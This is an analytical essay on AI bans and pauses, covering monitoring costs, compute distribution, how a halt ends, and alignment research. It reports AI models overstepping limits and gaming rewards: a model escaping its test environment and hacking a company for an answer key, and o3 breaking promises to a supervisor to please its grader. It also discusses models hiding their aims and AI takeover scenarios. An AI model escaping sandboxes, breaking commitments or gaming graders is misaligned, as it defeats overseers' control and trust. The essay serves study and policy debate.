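Bostrom does not judge overall whether the benefits of surveillance outweigh these dangers, and his paper deliberately says little about them. Some readers have overlooked this. A commenter on *Enlightenment values in a vulnerable world*, a critique of the paper, objected that the essay treated the panopticon as Bostrom's plan. The essayist conceded that the wording was sloppy, but pointed out that the essay elsewhere described Bostrom's case as only one consideration in favor.

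### How close would an AI ban come to this?

Monitoring large data centers is much less intrusive than a panopticon. Bostrom himself suggests starting with narrower measures in the most dangerous fields, such as tracking key materials and checking the backgrounds of laboratory staff. Chip monitoring is similarly narrow. MIRI's draft treaty would exempt up to 16 H100s from inspection, far more than ordinary households own.

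Bostrom also distinguishes the easy bomb from dangers that arise when a few powerful actors have strong reasons to take risks, possibly including a race to build superintelligence. He thinks agreements between governments matter most for these dangers. He is unsure that monitoring citizens would help, and it might even make conflict between states worse.

Restrictions on research would intrude much more on people's lives. MIRI's treaty could require inspectors to interview thousands of scientists and monitor their work. A commenter on the AI Futures Project's announcement would ideally make it illegal to train as an AI researcher, teach AI research or pay anyone to do it. As a lesser step, the commenter would share advanced knowledge only with researchers who had passed a security check, and cites American secrecy rules for radar as evidence that such restrictions can last.

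Governments have a mixed record of keeping technology secret. Bostrom notes that since 1946 American law has treated nuclear weapon designs as secret from the moment of their invention, but that several government agencies failed to suppress strong encryption in the 1970s and 1980s. Secrecy also makes it harder for the public to check what the government says about a danger, which was one reason the American magazine *The Progressive* published secrets about the hydrogen bomb in the late 1970s.

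Policing home computers would come closest to Bostrom's panopticon. The authorities would need monitoring software or chips in private machines, and some way to find machines without them. People use these computers for letters, medical records and political work, so a government with access to them would learn much more than whether someone was training an AI.

### Who controls the permitted computers?

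A halt would tend to preserve the present distribution of computing power, which is very uneven. Phillips-Robins and colleagues report that almost three quarters of the world's advanced AI computing clusters were in the United States in May 2025, and that the European Union has less than 5 percent of such computing power. Google holds about a quarter of the world total. Australia, Italy and South Korea appear to have no major AI clusters in operation. Under a long halt, countries like these would depend on foreign suppliers indefinitely, so they have a reason to demand guaranteed access before they sign an agreement.

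Under a prohibition, leading AI companies would lose the chance to build better models, but nobody else could legally train a model to replace theirs, so they might raise their prices. Permits would be valuable, since a 100 MW data center can earn more than $2 billion a year. Companies would lobby over who got them, and regulators would depend on the same companies for much of their expertise. Governments could limit the damage by auctioning permits or requiring companies to license their models to competitors. A slowdown would leave more room for newcomers, unless governments reserved large training runs for a fixed list of companies.

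The governments in charge would also be best able to cheat. Another commenter on the AI Futures Project's announcement thinks the American and Chinese governments could probably run secret projects with more computing power and knowledge than anyone else. Officials could also abuse their authority openly, for example by denying computing power to a critical newspaper or an opposition party.

Bostrom's argument does not require enforcement to be fair. He points out that one superpower dominant enough to impose emergency measures on everyone else would suffice for his purposes. People who want fair enforcement need a separate argument for it and rules that secure it, such as Baker and colleagues' requirement that several parties approve any action.

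Researchers at MIRI think the present course could leave power with even fewer people. Two governments that each need the other's consent would at least have to share power. But this is reassuring only if they remain rivals, since they could agree to use the monitoring system against everyone else.

### Costs rise as the hardware shrinks

All these costs depend on how much hardware dangerous AI requires, and better methods keep reducing that amount. The table assumes that a dangerous project needs 100,000 H100s today, that this number falls by two-thirds each year, and that a gaming computer is equivalent to a fifth of an H100.

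| Hardware needed | Whom monitors would have to watch | When |
|---|---|---|
| 100,000 H100s | Owners of large data centers | Today |
| 1,000 H100s | Small data centers and universities | In 4 years |
| 16 H100s | Anyone with two AI servers | In 8 years |
| 1 H100 | Every owner of an AI chip | In 10 years |
| A gaming computer | A large share of all households | In 12 years |

Nobody knows today's figure, and it may stop falling well before it reaches the value in the last row if the best methods work only at large scale. Limits on research could also slow the decline. If the figure fell threefold only every three years, reaching the last row's value would take 36 years.

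For a while, the extra cost would be mostly money. Parshall's figures imply 2,600 random visits a year for the United States, which would cost about €150 million at the IAEA's €57,000 per check. Catching runs a tenth as large would take 24,000 visits and cost about €1.4 billion, which the American government could easily afford.

The loss of liberty would grow more abruptly. Inspectors of large data centers visit companies that already have auditors and safety rules, but if dangerous AI could be built with single chips or gaming computers, inspectors would have to enter homes. AI would then be much more like Bostrom's bomb of glass and metal, and governments would have to choose between letting the ban lapse and watching nearly everyone. A temporary halt could end before they faced that choice if the alignment research was finished in time.

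## Would a working ban remove the need for alignment?

If governments found every chip, understood every training run and stopped every violator in time, nobody would build superintelligence without permission. But people would still use the AI they already had, and governments would have to decide whether to ever lift the ban.

### Models already in use

MIRI's draft treaty would let companies keep running existing models, and those models sometimes act against their developers' wishes. *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, an 80,000 Hours interview with Daniel Kokotajlo, describes one such case, the Hugging Face incident. According to the interview, an OpenAI model used previously unknown software flaws to escape its test environment, then hacked another company in search of an answer key. A halt that began the day before would not have prevented this, because the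 model already existed.

A commenter on the AI Futures Project's announcement of Plan A thinks that models already in wide use probably can't cause a loss of human control, however people combine them. That may be right about extinction, but these models might still cause smaller disasters, especially if a halt lasts for decades and people keep finding new things to connect them to.

Enforcement would also rely on AI. Some of the inspection methods described earlier need a model to read a company's code or its customers' conversations and report only violations, and inspectors would have to trust the model's judgment. In *Plan A’s problem with dry tinder*, Tom Davidson, a researcher at the think tank Forethought, suggests that because leaders might hesitate to punish a violator, highly reliable AI systems could bomb data centers without waiting for human approval. It would be reckless to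 try this without much better alignment than developers have now.

### How a halt ends

A temporary halt is supposed to last until developers can build more capable AI safely. Before it ends, someone therefore has to show that this is possible, which would be a result in alignment research.

In June 2026, Marina Favaro and Jack Clark of the Anthropic Institute, the company's research arm, argued that AI might soon be able to design its own successors. They wrote that the world would benefit from having "the option to slow or temporarily pause" frontier development, so that society and alignment research could keep up (quoted in Sloan, *The architecture of a pause*, 2026). The institute promised to help build systems that would let developers verify that others had stopped. Favaro and Clark also warned that if only one company stopped, its rivals would race ahead (TechCentral.ie, *Anthropic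 calls for pause of global AI development*, 2026).

Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic warns AI could soon build itself without human involvement*, describes the essay as urging an industrywide pause. The passage itself calls for the ability to pause, not a pause now.

A commentary published by NUS, a university in Singapore, objects that Anthropic did not say what would have to be true before development resumed ("a pause toward what, exactly?"). MIRI's draft lists conditions, such as years of demonstrated success in alignment, but people would still have to judge whether researchers had met them. The Internet Governance Project's *Anthropic tries to revive the AI pause* (2026) rejects the premise that self-improving software will become all-powerful, citing the group's own research. If that research is correct, halts and alignment are both less necessary than their supporters believe.

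Kokotajlo's greatest worry about Plan A is that regulators will approve something dangerous. In one scenario from the interview, a deal has worked for several years when a president who favors AI takes office. Alignment research has made real progress, and American companies say they can now build superintelligence safely. Other governments are only half convinced, but they let the companies proceed because they don't want to wreck the world economy over a danger that probably won't materialize. Kokotajlo puts the chance of total catastrophe at roughly 15 percent even if governments adopt Plan A.

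A permanent ban avoids this decision, but it requires people to give up the benefits of more capable AI forever, and it must never fail. Alignment research would still be valuable in case the ban failed. If a ban had a 1 percent chance of failing each year, it would have a 39 percent chance of failing within fifty years. If whoever then built the AI had a 90 percent chance of losing control of it, the total risk of losing control would be 35 percent. If published alignment research had reduced that 90 percent to 20, the total would be 8 percent.

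### What researchers know about alignment

A model may behave well because it pursues what its developers intend, or because it has learned what earns a high score. During reinforcement learning, a program called a grader awards the scores. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) tested whether models would follow the grader even against their developers' wishes. The team came from OpenAI and Apollo Research, which tests AI systems for dangerous behavior.

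The researchers trained each of two copies of the same model on thousands of invented news articles, memos and academic papers to change what it believed. They did this because simply telling a model what the grader wants and watching its response is unreliable, since the model may suspect a test. One copy learned that the grader rewarded finishing the task at any cost, while OpenAI's leadership wanted honesty. The other learned the reverse. Both copies then did the same coding task, in which the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a restricted tool that it needed to finish.

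If a model ignores the grader and follows the leadership, the first copy should keep its promise more often than the second. The researchers found the opposite in two versions of OpenAI's o3 saved at different stages of training.

| Version of o3 | Broke the promise when the grader rewarded finishing | Broke it when the grader rewarded honesty | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier in training | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
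| Late in training | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The late version broke its promise about 87 percent of the time before it read any of the documents. It became honest when it learned that honesty would earn a high score. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, the team's shorter account, reports that the gap between early and late versions also appeared in a test that tempted the model to falsify regulatory reports.

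The researchers also used harmless choices of programming style, such as single or double quotation marks. Across 14 coding tests, o3 increasingly sided with the grader as training continued, but its preferences among users, OpenAI's leadership and a fictional European law changed much less. This suggests o3 was not simply becoming more obedient to everyone. To check the method, the researchers trained three other models to each please a particular party. On a set of short programming tasks, the method correctly identified the party each model favored.

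These versions of o3 had received no safety training and were tested on a narrow range of tasks, so the study doesn't show that models on sale today break 87 percent of their promises. It still shows why a good score on an alignment test is weak evidence. A model that is honest only when it expects a reward for it can pass the same test as one that is reliably honest. Regulators deciding whether to end a halt would have to tell the two apart.

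Developers' own assessments are more encouraging. Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Opus 5 (July 2026) reports no new concerning alignment properties. It also says the company had judged Claude Fable 5, then its most capable model for general use, to pose very low alignment risk.

But Højmark and colleagues cite less reassuring findings from Anthropic's earlier reports. Internal measurements showed that Fable 5 distinguished between training tasks that were easier and harder to cheat on. This distinction grew during training, as did the model's unwritten reasoning about graders. When researchers suppressed the model's internal representation of the grader, its behavior changed and it earned less reward.

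Both kinds of finding can be true, because a model may be safe to use at its present level of ability and still have a tendency that would be dangerous in a more capable one. Similarly, in April Anthropic called Claude Mythos Preview its best-aligned model by a significant margin but thought it probably posed the greatest alignment-related risk so far, according to *Section 4a*, a summary of the model's system card. The model misbehaved less often but could do more harm when it did. For the danger to fall, alignment has to improve faster than capability, and a halt would help by keeping capability from increasing.

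### Can alignment research advance during a halt?

Kokotajlo doubts that people could finish the work alone, even in a decade, but finds it plausible that a billion aligned AI researchers, each thinking a hundred times as fast as a person, could finish it in a few years. Plan A therefore lets AI reach the level of the best human experts and pauses there. Such systems might be capable enough to do the research but weak enough for people to control.

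The AI Futures Project has tried out its ideas in about 100 role-playing exercises, roughly ten of which began with an American and Chinese agreement similar to Plan A. In one of these, the players limited how much compute companies could use for AI development but had no way to see what the companies did with it. To be safe, they kept lowering the limit. Few people could then work with advanced models, AI could not help with alignment research, and the research made little progress in several years. A new American administration lifted the limit, and misaligned AI took over.

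Kokotajlo thinks something like this happened about twice in these exercises. It illustrates how the time gained by a halt could be wasted, but it is weak evidence about how hard alignment is, because a player decides whether the AI is misaligned.

Some people want nearly the opposite policy. The commenter quoted earlier thinks the most promising alignment work is theoretical, like MIRI's, and will not need much compute for decades. If so, a halt would barely slow this research. The less compute the world had, the better, since a shortage would slow only the dangerous work.

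The study of reward-seeking shows what might be possible between these extremes. Training usually takes about six operations for each parameter and each token. One of the models in the study, OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, has about 120 billion parameters, and each copy read about 20 million tokens of invented documents:

6 × 120 billion × 20 million ≈ 1.4 × 10^19 FLOP

One H100 could run this experiment in about four hours at full speed. A hundred such experiments would together use less than 10^22 FLOP, the level at which monitoring begins under MIRI's treaty. Researchers could therefore do much of this work during a halt.

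However, the most important result came from comparing versions of o3 saved during a large training run. Under a halt, researchers could keep studying old versions like these for years, but they could not test whether a remedy still worked in a more capable model, because no one would be allowed to train one.

How much this matters depends on whether lessons from today's models apply to superintelligence. Scher and colleagues expect the hardest problems to appear only in systems so capable that humanity could not recover from a mistake. Kokotajlo adds that a very capable misaligned AI might hide its aims until it no longer had to, so tests might not reveal the problem in time. If they are right, experiments on existing models can't settle the question, and building more capable models to study would be dangerous. This is a good reason to want theory that predicts how a system will behave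 before anyone builds it.

Another commenter on Plan A thinks people may be further from understanding alignment than the ancient Greeks were from landing on the Moon, and would use a long halt to increase human intelligence. One of the plan's authors replied that a large increase across the whole population was almost impossible within 30 years and very unlikely even within 60. At a 1 percent risk of failure each year, a ban would have a 55 percent chance of lasting 60 years.

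### Allowing safety research but not capability research

A halt that allows alignment experiments needs a rule about which experiments count as alignment research. The AI Futures Project expects regulators to find this very difficult, because most research will probably improve both safety and capability. For example, a method that stops a model from cheating on programming tasks also makes it a more useful programmer.

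Under the project's compute-share rule, American companies could use only 5 percent of their compute to improve their models, after setting aside the shares for customers and safety research. The project assumes that the safety research would advance capabilities as much as using another 5 percent of compute on them directly. If so, a halt that ended all direct work on capabilities but kept the safety research would still have half as much capability research as the slowdown.

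The project would start by reserving only about 5 percent of compute for safety, so that companies could do little harm even if they misused all of it. But companies would have to publish this safety work, so they would be reluctant to use their newest code in it, and the results might not apply to the models where they matter most.

Kokotajlo fears that a company could disguise the training of a superintelligence as harmless alignment research, and that visiting auditors might not notice. Kokotajlo therefore wants companies to publish their research activity as it happens, so that rivals and outside scientists can examine it. But this openness would also help secret projects, so governments would have to decide whether disguised training or secret projects worried them more.

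### The danger of stored-up progress

Delaying dangerous AI to gain time for alignment can also make a later failure worse. Plan A, for example, restricts new algorithms but lets companies keep adding chips. Davidson compares this to stopping a fire outside a city and then constructing buildings from dry tinder inside it.

The fire in this comparison is an intelligence explosion. By the AI Futures Project's estimate, each tenfold increase in compute makes such an explosion about five times faster:

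increase in speed = 5^(number of tenfold increases in compute)

The table applies this to an explosion that would have taken a year in 2030.

| Year the deal collapses | Compute compared with 2030 | Increase in speed | Length of the explosion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2033 | 100 times | 25 times | About two weeks |
| 2040 | 10,000 times | About 600 times | About 14 hours |

Better methods would accumulate too. Under Plan A, researchers may publish algorithms that regulators forbid companies to use, and a government that broke the deal could start using all of them at once.

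The times in the table are probably too short. A LessWrong commenter on *Plan A’s problem with dry tinder* pointed out that some experiments take a fixed time. If an experiment takes a week, adding chips won't shorten it. But even a two-month explosion would end before other governments could complete the quick three-month response described earlier.

Davidson thinks the importance of this problem depends on what would have happened without Plan A. If AI was 99 percent likely to cause human extinction anyway, a faster explosion could hardly increase the risk. But if a chip shortage would have prevented an explosion and kept the risk at 10 percent, Plan A could greatly increase the risk by ending the shortage.

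Plan A responds to this problem by making the new chips easy to destroy. The United States would build its new data centers in a country such as Mongolia, within China's reach, and China would build its own in a country such as Canada. The chips would also stop working unless the rival government kept sending them permission to run.

Davidson doubts that either government would carry out the threat. A government that destroyed its rival's data centers would expect to lose its own, so fear of retaliation would discourage the punishment. In nuclear deterrence, that fear discourages the first attack. The punishing government would also have to destroy chip factories and robots, which by then might make up most of the economy, or the violator could quickly rebuild. The violator might also have already copied its models and methods to a safe place.

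Kokotajlo replies that destroying data centers should have serious consequences for the government that does it, so that nobody does it over a trade dispute. A government that was frightened enough would accept those consequences, and if no government was that frightened, the danger would probably be smaller. The last part of this reply assumes that governments judge the danger correctly, but Kokotajlo worries that they won't.

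Davidson leans toward reversing Plan A by stopping the growth in chips and letting algorithms improve slowly. Kokotajlo calls this a very reasonable alternative but sees several advantages in adding chips instead. One is that governments can destroy chips but can't uninvent an algorithm. Another is that new designs are more likely to defeat existing alignment methods than larger versions of familiar ones.

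Extra chips could also make it practical to use safer designs that are less efficient. Today's models usually write out their reasoning in words, which people can check. Future models might work more efficiently by reasoning in a form people can't read. If readable reasoning needed ten times as much compute, a growing supply of chips could provide the extra compute in a year or two.

Davidson accepts that adding chips is probably the safer way to increase capability if the deal holds. The case for starting with algorithms is that governments could easily allow more chips later, whereas owners would fiercely resist destroying chips they had already bought. This is a good argument when nobody knows how long a deal will last. Its main weakness is that better algorithms, unlike chips, leak to secret projects.

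### Would solved alignment make monitoring unnecessary?

If researchers found a method that reliably made a superintelligence do what its developers intended, governments could relax or lift the ban. They would still have reasons to monitor who was building what.

Some developers might not use the safe method. Kokotajlo compares alignment to seat belts and airbags, which make a car safer but also more expensive. If the method needed ten times as much compute, a developer in a hurry would be tempted to skip it. If twenty projects could build superintelligence and each independently had a 2 percent chance of building it carelessly, there would be a 33 percent chance that at least one did. Inspectors would have to check how each project trained its models, which is harder than confirming that nobody is training any.

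An AI aligned with a malicious user would make misuse easier. Kokotajlo expects society to manage most misuse by small groups, except with biological weapons, where attackers may have an advantage over defenders. A developer could train its model to refuse to help with such weapons, but someone with a copy of the model might be able to retrain it to comply.

Governments and companies could do much more damage. In another of the AI Futures Project's exercises, developers aligned their AI, but the American president used it to become a dictator and divided the world with China's leader. Other countries and many Americans tried to stop this and failed. Kokotajlo also worries that a company might secretly train its models to influence elections. Counting chips would not reveal this, so outsiders would need to know what goals the company had trained into its models.

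Solving alignment could even weaken a treaty. Both MIRI's plan and Plan A depend on leaders fearing that superintelligence will escape everyone's control. Once leaders knew how to control it, a government that hoped to dominate the others would have less reason to hold back. Its rivals would still have a strong reason to stop it, and they would need monitoring to know when to act.

Aligned AI could improve that monitoring by reading far more records than human inspectors can. Davidson suggests that it might enforce a ban on dangerous methods indefinitely. Rival governments would first have to agree on whose instructions the AI should follow.
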